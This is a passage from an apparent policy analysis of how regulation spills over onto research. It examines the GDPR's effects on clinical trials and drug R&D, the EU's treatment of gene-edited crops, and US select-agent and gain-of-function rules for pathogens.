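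The disagreement matters more for trials than for most uses of data because sponsors need permission before they start. Brodahl and Dhont (2022), in *Interplay between the EU Clinical Trials Regulation and the GDPR*, describe data protection compliance as one of the criteria for authorising a trial, so an unresolved legal question can delay enrolment of the first patient. Hospitals and universities are cautious too. Martin and von Grafenstein cite a large German research hospital that shared very little clinical data despite political pressure and enthusiastic researchers, and a Nordic consortium whose members reported spending more time on GDPR compliance than on research during a three-year project. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that legal permission to use data does little good if an institution's lawyers are afraid to rely on it.

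### The Schrems II ruling

The research allowances also do little for a trial that has to send its data to the United States. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protections the EU does not consider adequate. European and American officials negotiated agreements to allow transfers, but the EU's highest court struck down the first in 2015 and the second, the Privacy Shield, on 16 July 2020. Lawyers call the second ruling *Schrems II*, after the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. Over 5,300 companies had relied on the Privacy Shield.

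The Schrems II case concerned Facebook, and the court worried that American intelligence agencies could read Europeans' data. The ruling also applied to medical data, such as results from blood samples and scans. Companies could still use standard contract clauses approved by the Commission, but they now had to assess the destination country's law and practice and add safeguards where these fell short. A hospital in Lyon sending trial results to Boston, for example, would in effect need an opinion on American surveillance law. *Reconciling the biomedical data commons and the GDPR* describes these requirements as a heavy burden for health organisations.

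Liss, Peloquin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Schrems II for the cross-border transfer of clinical research data*, report that the Schrems II ruling sharply limited the sharing of clinical research data with the United States. They argue that organisations could satisfy the court by coding the data before export and using suitable contracts. A new transatlantic agreement followed in July 2023, but opponents soon challenged it in court, so a company planning a ten-year drug programme still cannot be sure which rules will apply at the end.

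### Fewer trials and fewer new partners

The best evidence on the trials themselves comes from Sukhun Kang and Jennifer Kao. They measured each company's exposure by how much it had relied on EU trial sites before the law. A company with 60% of its sites in the EU would count as far more exposed than one with 10%, wherever the companies were headquartered.

The companies most exposed to the GDPR ran about 18% fewer Phase II trials after it took effect, according to *Unintentionally, EU Data Protections Impede Development of New Medicines*, a summary of Kang and Kao's research in UCLA Anderson Review, which is published by Kao's business school. The decline was immediate and lasting. Trials under the GDPR also covered fewer diseases, took longer and were less likely to be completed, and companies used fewer sites in the EU. The affected companies also enrolled fewer patients, according to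 Kang and Kao's abstract in *The Economics of Pharmaceutical and Medical Innovation* (2026), an American Economic Association conference programme.

Companies also started fewer joint trials with new partners and slightly more with existing ones, and the total fell. The GDPR gives companies a reason to prefer existing partners, because they remain responsible for securing personal data after they share it. Checking a new partner's systems and negotiating a data contract take time, and a mistake can lead to a large fine. A company has already done most of this work for an existing partner. Young firms, which have few existing partners, accounted for the decline in collaborations. The UCLA summary also describes small firms as much worse hit than large ones, but the January 2026 abstract reports little variation by size. The abstract is the researchers' own account, so a firm's age probably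 matters more than its size.

This design has advantages over the studies of apps and cloud storage. It compares drug companies with other drug companies, and because the fall began immediately, neither the pandemic nor *Schrems II* can have started it. The main weakness is that companies with many EU sites were presumably often European, so the estimate could include the effects of other European problems, such as Brexit, which was disrupting drug regulation in 2018 and 2019. The less exposed companies may also have picked up partners, patients or investigators that the exposed ones gave up, in which case 18% overstates the net loss to medicine. Neither problem seems large enough to account for the whole effect.

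### A larger fall in research spending

Koski, an economist at the Finnish institute ETLA, studied research spending rather than trials, using data from 2013 to 2023 on 390 drug and biotechnology firms among the world's top research investors. The treated firms were headquartered in the EU or its close neighbours, or in the United Kingdom, Japan or South Korea, all of which adopted strict privacy laws during the period. The comparison firms came from countries that did not, and 90% of these firms were American. Koski paired treated and comparison firms that had similar sales, profits and staff numbers in 2015, then estimated the gap in research spending for each year relative to the year before the law.

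| Years after the law | All drug and biotech firms | EU firms against US firms | Industries using little personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8% | +5% | +1% |
| 1 | −10% | −13% | −4% |
| 2 | +2% | −3% | +1% |
| 3 | −24% | −33% | +1% |
| 4 | −39% | −40% | −5% |

Only the falls in years 3 and 4 (2021 and 2022 for Europe) for drug and biotech firms are statistically significant. The year 4 figure comes only from European firms, because South Korea's 2020 reform and Japan's 2022 reform came too late for either country to have a fourth year in the data. The margin of error for year 4 runs from a fall of about 20% to a fall of about 53%.

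Firms without foreign affiliates cut their research spending by 63% after four years, compared with 27% for multinationals. Small and medium-sized firms cut theirs by 50%, compared with 28% for large ones. Koski attributes the first gap to multinationals' ability to move data-heavy work to countries with looser rules, which purely domestic firms can't do. The explanation is reasonable, but the estimates are so imprecise that either gap could be due to chance.

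As a check on the approach, the last column of the table covers food, drink, car and general industrial companies. These companies rarely need personal data for their research, so a privacy law should barely affect them, and Koski found no significant change. This makes it unlikely that European companies of every kind were falling behind American ones.

### Could something else explain the fall?

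Koski found that research spending hardly changed for three years, which is hard to reconcile with the immediate fall in trials that Kang and Kao found. Part of the delay makes sense, since a trial that began in 2017 still costs money in 2020. Koski suggests that the *Schrems II* ruling of July 2020 amplified the effect. If so, the firms that send the most data across the Atlantic should have suffered most, but multinationals suffered less than domestic firms. The explanation could still hold if domestic firms depend on American contractors and partners, but Koski's data do not show whether they do.

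The pandemic is a more serious rival explanation. Investors put very large sums into biotechnology in 2020 and 2021, particularly in the United States, and American firms would have spent much of that money on research in 2021 and 2022, when the gap opened. Koski does not test for this, and the check on food and car companies cannot detect it because those industries had no such boom. The boom would also have left small domestic biotech firms in Europe furthest behind, since they depend most on local investors, and this is the same pattern expected from the privacy law. Europe had successes, such as the German vaccine maker BioNTech, but a few successful firms have little influence on an estimate that gives each firm roughly equal weight.

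The American comparison group raises other doubts. Even after matching, these firms spent almost twice as much on research on average as European and Asian firms with similar sales (€175 million against €92 million), so they seem to be a more research-driven kind of company. Koski's data also combine the world's top 2,500 research investors with the EU's top 1,000. An American firm that cuts its research budget can therefore drop out of the study, while a European firm that makes the same cut can stay in. This would make American spending appear to grow faster than it did. The figures are also in euros, and the dollar was about 12% stronger against the euro at the end of 2022 than at the end of 2017, which would further inflate American growth. Koski reports no correction for the exchange rate, although controlling for each firm's sales may remove some of the distortion.

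The American group could also bias the result in the opposite direction, as in the venture capital studies, because many American drug companies run trials in Europe under the GDPR.

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation can explain less. It replaced separate national applications with a single EU portal, and some sponsors may have delayed trials while they learned the new system. Because it took effect at the end of January 2022 and was optional for new trials in its first year, it may have contributed to the fall in year 4 but cannot explain the fall in year 3 or the immediate effect that Kang and Kao found.

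The size of Koski's estimate, a 39% reduction in research spending, is the hardest part to accept. If trials take up about 48% of research spending, an 18% cut in trials would reduce the total by about 9%, or somewhat more because the remaining trials were smaller. To reach 39% through trials alone, companies would have had to cut their trial spending by about four fifths. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with industry totals. Drug research spending in Europe grew by 68% between 2010 and 2022, to €47.0 billion, while American spending grew by 85%, to €71.5 billion. If the law had reduced European spending by 39%, Europe would have spent about €77 billion in 2022 without it, more than the United States. The comparison is rough, because these totals are based on where the research takes place and Koski's are based on where companies have their headquarters, but it suggests that a large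 part of the 39% has some other cause.

Privacy law probably reduced drug research by European firms, since two quite different measures of that research fell while industries that use little personal data were unaffected. Kang and Kao's estimate of 18% is a better guide to the size of the reduction than Koski's 39%.

### Trials abroad and Finnish registries

Yom-Tov and Ofran (2022) argue in *Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California* that the GDPR led some clinical trials to move out of Europe. Using two international trial registries, they fitted a straight line to the monthly number of new trials from January 2011 to May 2018, extended it to July 2021 and compared it with the actual numbers. The number of new Phase I and II trials rose well above the line in countries without strict privacy laws. The increase was largest in less free countries, led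 by Pakistan, Turkey and Mexico.

Martin and von Grafenstein reject Yom-Tov and Ofran's study, for mostly good reasons. The study fits a single trend to numbers that had fluctuated for years, and it groups EU members with countries whose privacy laws the EU considers adequate. Martin and von Grafenstein also object that it ignores the pandemic. This is a little unfair, because Yom-Tov and Ofran repeated the analysis without Covid-19 trials, though that does not account for other trials that hospitals postponed.

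The results fit the theory poorly. Among the countries in the privacy group, the largest falls were in Japan and South Korea, which did not apply the GDPR. The number of trials in GDPR countries did not change significantly on the main registry, though Phase II trials in those countries fell on the other registry. A rise in Pakistan without a clear fall in Europe is weak evidence that trials moved. Yom-Tov and Ofran acknowledge that they cannot prove the laws caused the changes.

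Simple counts for the years before the pandemic are also mixed. The Cato Institute's *How Data Localization Restrictions Hurt Health Care* compares 2015–2017 with 2018–2019 in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. Trials there funded by the US National Institutes of Health fell by 47.5%, while such trials inside the United States rose by 20.7%. But the total number of trials in the four countries rose by 17.5%, slightly more than in the United States. This increase is the hardest finding to reconcile with the view that the GDPR drove trials out of Europe. It is compatible with Kang and Kao's result if less exposed companies and universities started more trials. The drop in American-funded trials fits their finding that companies avoided new partners.

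The Finnish evidence concerns medical research that reuses existing health records instead of recruiting patients. Brück, Sanmark and Ponkilainen (2024), in *European health regulations reduce registry-based research*, counted the permits that Finland's university hospitals and its national data authority, Findata, gave for such studies between 2014 and 2023. The GDPR did not reduce the number of permits, but the number fell after Finland's Secondary Use Act of 2020 imposed extra conditions on reusing health and social records. By 2023, new permits were 46.9% below the earlier trend.

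That estimate also extends a straight-line trend through the pandemic, so it shares some of the relocation study's weakness, and the exact percentage is not very reliable. The estimate does fit the German and Nordic anecdotes, in which local rules and caution caused much of the harm. The GDPR is still partly responsible, because it lets member states add conditions on research, as Finland did.

Finland has since narrowed the act. From 1 January 2026 it no longer applies to obtaining register data for clinical trials, according to the Finnish medicines agency Fimea's *Amendments to the Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social* (2025), and the bodies that review a trial now decide whether it needs such data. The EU is moving towards more central control of health records with its European Health Data Space, a system for sharing them across member states. The new system has much in common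 with the Finnish act, and Brück and colleagues fear that it will bring the same delays to the rest of Europe.

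## European GMO law and gene-edited crops

European law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) came to cover gene-edited crops, even though scientists developed most gene-editing techniques after the law was written. The law defines GMOs by how a breeder changed the plant's genes, with an exception for older methods. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that this exception does not include gene editing.

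### The 2001 definition

Plant breeders need genetic variation to select from. For decades they have created more of it through *mutagenesis*, which exposes seeds or plants to radiation or chemicals that change DNA at random. Breeders then pick out the few plants with a useful change. *Transgenesis*, a later technique, inserts a gene from another species, such as a bacterial gene that makes maize poisonous to insects. Transgenic crops were the main public worry when the EU adopted *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), the law on releasing GMOs into the environment.

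The directive defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has changed in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or natural recombination. Anyone who wants to sell one needs an authorisation, which requires an assessment of the risks to health and the environment. The seller must then label, trace and monitor the product.

Read literally, this definition includes plants bred with radiation, which European farmers had grown for years. An annex therefore exempts organisms produced by "mutagenesis", without specifying which kinds. The preamble adds that the directive should not apply to techniques that breeders have conventionally used in a number of applications and that have a long safety record.

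Gene editing fits this scheme awkwardly. CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, dates from 2012. It uses an enzyme to cut DNA at a chosen place. The plant repairs the cut imperfectly, which leaves a small mutation, and breeders can then remove the editing tool by crossing the plants, so that no foreign DNA remains. The mutation can be identical to one caused by radiation, though the breeder chose its location.

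### The 2018 ruling

The question reached the Court of Justice of the European Union through Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other associations. They wanted France to apply its GMO rules to herbicide-tolerant crops bred by mutagenesis. The French government replied that any danger came from how farmers grew these crops and that the new targeted mutations resembled spontaneous ones. In January 2018 the court's Advocate General advised the judges, in a non-binding opinion, that mutagenesis should be exempt.

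In its *Judgment of the Court* (2018) of 25 July, the European Court of Justice held that all mutagenesis produces GMOs, because the EU's 2001 GMO directive lists it as a technique of genetic modification. The directive exempts mutagenesis from its rules, but the court read this exemption strictly because it departs from the general rule. The word "mutagenesis" alone did not settle which methods the legislature had meant, so the court relied on the preamble and limited the exemption to methods with a long safety record. Methods that appeared or mostly developed after 2001 fall under the directive.

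The judges also reasoned that the risks of gene-edited crops might be similar to those of transgenic crops. Editing a plant's own genes can have the same effects as adding a foreign one, and it lets breeders produce new varieties much faster and in greater numbers than random mutagenesis does. Speed is a reasonable argument for watching the technology as a whole, but it is little help in judging whether any particular edited plant is dangerous.

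The judges read the directive as always having been meant to include techniques like gene editing, which would make any loss of gene-editing research a direct effect. The loss could instead be called a spillover because the legislature of 2001 was mainly dealing with transgenic crops and could not have weighed the harm to a tool that nobody had yet invented.

*Europe's first and last field trial of gene-edited plants?* (Faure and Napier, 2018) describes a trial at Rothamsted Research, an English agricultural institute, where researchers sowed edited *Camelina*, an oilseed plant, on 5 June 2018. The British government had agreed that the plants were not GMOs, because traditional breeding could have produced the same mutations and no foreign DNA remained. Seven weeks later, as the plants were setting seed, the ruling reclassified them as GMOs. The researchers could finish the trial only because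 they had happened to plant the edited lines inside an authorised trial of transgenic *Camelina*.

The edits switched off copies of the *FAD2* gene, raising the oleic acid content of the seed oil. Farmers have long grown soybean, rapeseed and sunflower varieties with mutations in the same gene. Faure and Napier also point out that edited plants can hardly build up the long safety record the court's test requires when the rules make them so difficult to grow.

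### What breeders reported

Euroseeds, the European seed industry's umbrella organisation, provides the most detailed evidence on how companies reacted. It surveyed 62 plant breeding companies between January and May 2020, and Jorasch (2020) reports the results in *Potential, Challenges, and Threats for the Application of New Breeding Techniques*. About 53% of the companies were small, with a turnover of up to €50 million, 37% were medium-sized and 10% were large, with a turnover above €450 million.

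| Response to the ruling | Small and medium-sized firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped or reduced gene-editing research | about 40% | 33% |
| Turned product development towards markets outside the EU | about 20% | 100% |
| Kept research at the same level, at least for some projects | about 50% | not reported in the text |

Firms could give more than one answer because the effect differed between crops and projects, so a company may have cut one project and continued another. The large-firm column covers about six companies, so "33%" is two of them.

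Small firms mostly sell within the EU and have few facilities elsewhere, so they couldn't move work abroad as large firms did. The ruling led large firms to redirect some of their work towards crops for other markets and perhaps to relocate some laboratories and field trials. Jorasch argues that counting firms understates the loss to Europe, since those that moved work abroad have the biggest research budgets. That is plausible, but the survey did not measure spending.

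Research continued at about half of the smaller firms partly because the directive regulates organisms, not the knowledge gained from them. A breeder can use CRISPR in the laboratory to switch off a gene, learn what it does, and then look for a natural variant of the gene to use in ordinary crossing, so the variety that reaches farmers is not a GMO. One company told Euroseeds that it had kept gene editing only for this kind of research and had dropped product development with partners. The directive still limits such research, because researchers often need a field trial to see what a gene does, and a field trial of an edited plant needs GMO consent.

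Euroseeds wanted the law changed, and it ran the survey to supply data to a European Commission study that might lead to a change. Its members therefore had an incentive to describe the damage as severe. Jorasch, who works for Euroseeds, says the companies had no influence on the analysis, but they could still have exaggerated in their answers. The survey also has no comparison group and relies on managers to judge what their firm would have done otherwise, a weakness it shares with the German survey on privacy law. In its favour, more than 90% of Euroseeds' own research-active members replied, so the result doesn't come only from the firms most unhappy with the law. Euroseeds also reported that half the smaller firms carried on, a finding it might have left out if it had set out to exaggerate.

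*The Economics of Regulating New Plant Breeding Technologies* (Wesseler, Politiek and Zilberman, 2019) reports an earlier academic survey with similar findings. The researchers contacted 72 Dutch breeding companies in February 2019, and 33 replied. About 70% agreed that the ruling negatively affected their investment in CRISPR, and 61% agreed that it harmed their competitiveness. Vegetable seed companies reported the strongest effects. Only 15% were adopting an equally important alternative. Three respondents said they were moving research outside the EU, and two of these had their main market there.

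Managers rated how far they agreed with a statement, so their answers show that harm was widespread but not how large it was. A few firms reported no losses. One company with fewer than ten employees said it could not afford the new techniques anyway and profited slightly from the EU's restrictions on them. Comparing firms that use CRISPR with firms that do not would count this gain as part of the harm.

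Sixty-one percent of firms (not necessarily the same ones) also expected the EU to relax its rules within five years. Companies that expect a change have reason to keep a small team going. Jorasch found the same behaviour among some smaller firms, whose main goal was to be ready for a new law. This suggests that the ruling would have done more damage if breeders had thought it permanent.

### The patent pool

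The ruling also slowed work on a platform for licensing CRISPR patents that many breeders would have shared. The basic patents have several owners, so a company that wants to sell an edited crop may need several licences. Before the ruling in July 2018, agricultural companies had begun planning the platform, which would offer these licences on fair terms. *European GMO ruling stems CRISPR patent pool efforts*, an article in the trade magazine Managing IP, reports that the ruling halted the plan.

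Unnamed company lawyers told Managing IP that European CRISPR patents had lost value, and one said that his firm would have taken up the technology but was now very unlikely to. Claudia Hallebach, head of legal affairs at the German seed company KWS and the only person quoted by name, was more cautious. She said that the urgency had "decreased somewhat" and that a platform would remain relevant. The delay could still have affected crops meant for other continents, because breeders need the same licences there.

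### Patent shares

Articles about the ruling often cite patent shares as proof of harm. *The evolving landscape around genome editing in agriculture* (Schmidt, Belisle and Frommer, 2020) argues that the ruling damaged agricultural innovation, citing Europe's 8% share of agricultural CRISPR patents, compared with 26% for the United States and 60% for China.

The figures cannot be used this way because almost all of the patents must predate the ruling. The figures come from a survey of CRISPR patents that Martin-Laffon, Kuntz and Ricroch published in June 2019. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after its first filing, so an invention filed the day after the ruling would normally have become public in January 2020. Applicants can ask for earlier publication, so the survey may include a few later filings.

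The shares could still reflect the directive itself, since the legal status of edited plants had been unclear for years. Wesseler and colleagues cite figures from the same patent survey that allow a rough check. The EU had 18 of 374 agricultural patent families (a family is the set of applications for one invention), or 4.8%. Schmidt and colleagues' 8% may be higher because it includes European countries outside the EU. In medicine, where the rules on selling GM crops do not apply, the EU's share was lower, at 3.1% (19 of 614 families). It was 12% in industrial uses and about 7% in improvements to the technique.

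If crop regulation were the main cause of Europe's weakness in CRISPR patenting, agriculture should be its worst field, and it is not. Wesseler and colleagues read the low medical share as evidence that crop rules had spilled over into medicine, but a general weakness in CRISPR patenting is a simpler explanation. China's share is not evidence that permissive rules encourage patenting either, since China had not yet set up a framework for edited plants, as Schmidt and colleagues note.

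Newer patent data would be only a partial improvement. Several companies told Managing IP that they would probably seek worldwide protection despite the ruling, so a European breeder could keep filing patents while moving its products elsewhere.

### The 2026 regulation

The Commission's 2021 study concluded that the GMO rules were unfit for some of the new techniques. One reason was that the rules are hard to enforce when an edited plant and a conventional one have the same DNA, because no laboratory test can tell them apart. The EU adopted its *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old GMO rules bind edited plants until then.

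The regulation applies to plants changed by targeted mutagenesis or by *cisgenesis*, which inserts genetic material that breeders could have brought in by crossing. It sorts them into two categories. Category 1 plants are treated like conventional ones, after the authorities have checked that they qualify. For targeted mutagenesis, the main conditions are:

- each insertion or substitution involves at most 20 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, while deletions can be any length;
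- each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein has at most three changes;
- the plant has at most 20 changes for each copy of its basic genome, so a species with six copies, such as bread wheat, may have more than a species with two.

Everything else falls into category 2, which stays under an adapted version of the GMO rules. The Rothamsted *Camelina*, with its small mutations and no foreign DNA, would probably belong in category 1.

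Inf'OGM, a French publication critical of GMOs, argued that some plants could meet the criteria in the Commission's draft even though conventional selection would need billions of years to produce them. A limit on the size and number of genetic changes only roughly approximates what breeding could achieve, and it does not measure risk.

The rules also still depend partly on breeding technique. A plant edited to tolerate herbicides, or to produce a known insecticide, cannot enter category 1. According to the regulation's preamble, herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique", yet the restriction does not apply to a tolerant variety bred with radiation. The exclusion will probably prevent little research, since herbicide tolerance made up only about 5% of the breeding goals that companies reported to Euroseeds.

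The regulation leaves out animals, fungi and microorganisms, on the grounds that scientists know less about them, so a laboratory that edits yeast or cattle gains nothing from the reform. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti count this exclusion among the reform's remaining limits in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (2024, since revised). Organic farmers may not use plants of either category.

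### Technique or product

Rules in other countries depend more on the finished plant. Schmidt and colleagues describe Argentina's 2015 rule, the first of its kind, under which a plant counts as a GMO only if it contains a new combination of genetic material. In Canada, regulation depends on whether a plant is novel, meaning that it lacks a history of safe use.

England has had its own regime since Brexit. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 exempts a plant from the GMO rules if traditional breeding could have produced its genetic changes, and companies have been able to apply to market such plants since November 2025. Scotland and Wales did not adopt the act. Northern Ireland follows EU law on GMOs under its post-Brexit trade arrangement, the Windsor Framework. In its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), the British environment department, Defra,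 treated the new EU regulation as falling within that framework.

| Law | Trigger | A plant with one small edit and no foreign DNA |
|---|---|---|
| EU, after the 2018 ruling | Technique, except for older mutagenesis | Full GMO rules |
| EU, from July 2028 | Technique, then the size, number and purpose of the changes | Usually exempt after a check |
| England | Whether traditional breeding could have produced the changes | Exempt from GMO rules after a notification |
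| Argentina | New combination of genetic material | Exempt from GMO rules |
| Canada | Novelty | Depends on the trait |

A product-based trigger handles future techniques better because it does not depend on a list of methods. But it has its own spillover, since a novelty test can cover an unusual plant bred by ordinary crossing, which a rule on gene technology would not. Regulators also have to judge each plant, which takes more work than checking how the breeder made it.

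### Would a corrected definition bring the work back?

In the Euroseeds survey, all the large companies, 86% of the medium-sized ones and nearly 70% of the small ones said they would invest, or invest more, in gene editing if the EU stopped treating the products as GMOs. The new regulation lets researchers test whether they do.

Field trials, research staff numbers and spending on gene editing are good measures of the change's effect because they can be compared with levels before it. The number of plants in the EU's public database of category 1 plants is a poor measure because the database will start from zero, so any entry will look like growth. Researchers could repeat the Euroseeds and Dutch surveys with the same firms and ask for budgets this time.

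A difference-in-differences study could compare edited plants with edited microbes and animals in the same countries, since the microbes and animals stay under the old rules. Comparing European with American breeders would help control for worldwide changes in the technology. As with the GDPR, the start date will be hard to choose. The Commission proposed the reform in July 2023, and many Dutch breeders expected something like it in 2019, so part of any recovery will come before July 2028. A study that uses 2028 as the starting point would underestimate the effect.

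If European work increases, researchers would also need to separate new projects from those that large firms bring back from abroad, which matter to Europe but add little to the world's total. Small firms would provide better evidence because most of them could not move their work abroad. If they do not return to gene editing, the ruling may have done lasting damage by depriving them of staff and experience while large competitors continued abroad. Alternatively, the ruling may never have been their main obstacle, since smaller firms also complained about patents and a lack of money and expertise. Asking firms that cut projects after 2018 whether they have restarted them would help to distinguish these explanations.

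The Commission must publish its first report between three and seven years after the first decision under the regulation, and a full evaluation two to three years after that. The evaluation cannot appear before the summer of 2033, 15 years after the ruling.

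## Security rules for dangerous pathogens and the microbiology around them

The European GMO directive depends on the technique a breeder used, while American security rules for dangerous microbes have used two other criteria. The select agent rules cover a list of named organisms and toxins. Limits on *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability, depend on what an experiment might produce. Officials wrote both to prevent deliberate or accidental outbreaks. But many microbiologists study everyday infections, and they share laboratories, staff and grant money with colleagues who work on potential weapons.

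### The select agent list

Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the list to an incident in 1995. Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, used a forged letterhead to pose as a laboratory and ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. Police recovered the vials unopened from his car. No law prohibited the purchase, so Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

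In 1996 Congress told the health department to list the agents that could severely threaten public health. The first list had 42 entries. From April 1997 any laboratory that shipped or received a listed agent had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but a laboratory that only kept old stocks did not. This gap mattered in 2001, when someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail and killed five people. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held anthrax, and the CDC's records were probably incomplete.

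The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose and barred "restricted persons" from handling select agents. That category includes people with serious criminal convictions, unlawful drug users, anyone ever committed to a mental institution, and most nationals of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 extended registration to the possession and use of select agents. Laboratories had to limit access to people with a legitimate need and send their names and fingerprints to the government for a security check. The act also allowed inspections, added lists of animal and plant diseases, and required a review of the health list at least every two years. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities had registered and the government had approved over 13,000 people.

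The rules soon hampered research on Valley fever, a lung disease that infects tens of thousands of Americans a year. The fungus that causes it lives in the soil of the American Southwest and was then a select agent. Nearly two years after Congress tightened the law, the magazine The Scientist reported that John Galgiani, who directed a Valley fever centre at the University of Arizona, could no longer get samples to study an epidemic in the state. The laboratories that had supplied him with strains from sick patients found the new rules so burdensome that they were destroying the samples.

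Microbiologists feared that the same thing was happening to research collections generally. Morse accepts that some curators may have destroyed their collections to avoid registering them, but points out that nobody knows how many collections were already disappearing for lack of money.

### Anthrax, Ebola and an unlisted bacterium

In a 2010 study, Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested the effect of the two laws by counting American papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002. They left out papers that the rules would not affect, such as review articles. For comparison, they also counted papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that has never been on the list.

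The number of anthrax and Ebola papers rose markedly after 2002 because federal funding surged. But CIDRAP's *'Select agent' regulations may have boosted cost of research* (2010) and Morse both report that the number of papers per dollar fell. The last column of the table expresses this as the change in cost per paper.

| Organism | On the list? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by |
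|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.67 |
| Ebola | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.33 |
| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.53 |

The study's best-known result is that select agent research became two to five times more expensive. Casman told the journalist Bob Grant for *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that the cost rose roughly fivefold for anthrax and twofold for Ebola. These are before-and-after changes, not adjusted for the rise in the cost of *Klebsiella* research.

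One reading of that rise is that research was becoming more expensive everywhere, in which case the *Klebsiella* figure shows what would have happened to anthrax and Ebola without the laws. Dividing by that figure leaves anthrax papers about 3.7 times as expensive as expected and Ebola papers about 1.5 times. Some of the rise was probably general. Morse notes that universities were making scientists pay more of their own salaries out of grants, which raises the cost of every paper. Congress also doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, between 1998 and 2003, and output rarely keeps up with such a fast increase in funding.

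Alternatively, the security laws may have raised the cost of *Klebsiella* research too. A university that registers a laboratory for anthrax may have to pay for guards, inventories and safety officers, and some of that money could come from overheads that all its microbiologists share. In that case, the laws multiplied the cost of anthrax papers by the full 5.67 and, through spillover, the cost of *Klebsiella* papers by up to 1.53, even though they did not cover *Klebsiella*. Subtracting the *Klebsiella* trend would then understate the harm.

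Both explanations could be true, and the study cannot separate them. Authors entered and left anthrax and Ebola research faster after 2002, but the *Klebsiella* researchers showed no such change, which counts slightly against a spillover through staff. A better test would compare *Klebsiella* papers from universities with and without registered laboratories. If the cost per paper rose equally in both groups, the cause was probably general.

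Losses should be compared as proportions, because a general increase in salaries or prices raises costs by the same proportion in every field and so takes more papers per million dollars from a field that began with more. Ebola research lost 8 papers per million dollars and *Klebsiella* research lost 9, so comparing simple differences would suggest that the laws did Ebola research no harm.

Even the adjusted figure for anthrax probably overstates the effect of the rules. The surge in funding coincided with the laws and targeted the same organisms. Money for vaccines and animal studies yields fewer papers than money for basic biology, and papers appear years after the grants that paid for them. Morse makes part of this argument, noting that the study did not consider what kind of research the money bought or the rising price of laboratory animals. Morse co-chaired the committee that designed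 the 1996 framework and so is not neutral, but the objection is sound.

Other evidence suggests that the rules burdened researchers. In a survey of select agent researchers in 2004 and 2005, about 40% said they had used research funds to pay for required security upgrades. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army institute, told Grant that clearance to enter its highest-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010, she said, new arrivals waited six to nine months for access even to the lower-security training laboratory. Some of that delay came from the Army's own rules, which are stricter than federal law.

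### Collaboration at home and abroad

Some of the feared harms did not appear. CMU Portugal's summary *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that there was no mass exodus of American scientists and that research did not become concentrated in a few "gatekeeper" institutions. More organisations took part after 2002, and the Army's laboratories became much more collaborative. Many of the newcomers soon left, though Morse suggests this may just reflect graduate students changing fields after their degrees.

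Joint papers by American and foreign authors increased for Ebola. For anthrax, they declined only in research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. American scientists stopped working with some foreign institutions and worked more closely with others.

The anthrax result is odd, because the security rules apply least to work without dangerous bacteria. Foreign partners or university lawyers may have avoided anything with "anthrax" in the title out of caution, which would be a spillover onto research the rules do not target. But foreign scientists may also have had less reason to join such projects once American teams had plenty of money. The study did not examine whether export licences contributed.

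Most of the scientists the team interviewed said their partnerships had survived but had become slower and more tedious. Hensley described one that had stalled. Hensley's laboratory had spent nine months trying to get a German institute's samples of a haemorrhagic fever virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan, and still did not have them. Other countries had by then adopted strict laws of their own, which Hensley said made foreign partners hesitant to share samples. A personal essay by a scientist at the Institut Pasteur in France, *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* (Goossens, 2024), describes the layers of regulation that built up around anthrax work from the early 2000s. It ends with the hope that the institute's anthrax research will one day restart.

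Germany chose not to pass new biosecurity legislation after 2001, relying instead on laws dating back to 1900 about the safe handling of infectious organisms. Comparing German and American papers on *Klebsiella* would help show whether the rise in the cost of studying it was worldwide.

The list's effect on security is even harder to measure. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and accidental releases between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. In 3,412 transfers between laboratories, only one agent was confirmed lost, and the FBI concluded that a shipping facility had destroyed it. There are no comparable records for the years before the laws. Many listed organisms also occur naturally in the United States, where a trained person could find them without entering a laboratory. Even so, 93.4% of the select agent researchers who answered a later survey agreed that the government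 should regulate these agents.

### The 2014 pause

A list of organisms does not distinguish between experiments, so in September 2014 the government introduced a policy on *dual-use* research, meaning work whose results others could misuse. The policy combined a list of 15 pathogens with a description of worrying outcomes, such as resistance to treatment or easier spread. Officials checked a few hundred projects on the 15 pathogens and found that only a handful met the description, according to Medical Xpress (2014). Scientists had to watch for new concerns as their work progressed and report them to their institutions, which could lose federal money if they failed to follow the policy.

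The White House went further a month later, after a series of accidents at CDC laboratories. It stopped funding new projects that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. It also asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily, whoever was funding it (BioWorld, *Regulatory front*, 2014). The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall called the plan "a knee-jerk reaction" in Scientific American.

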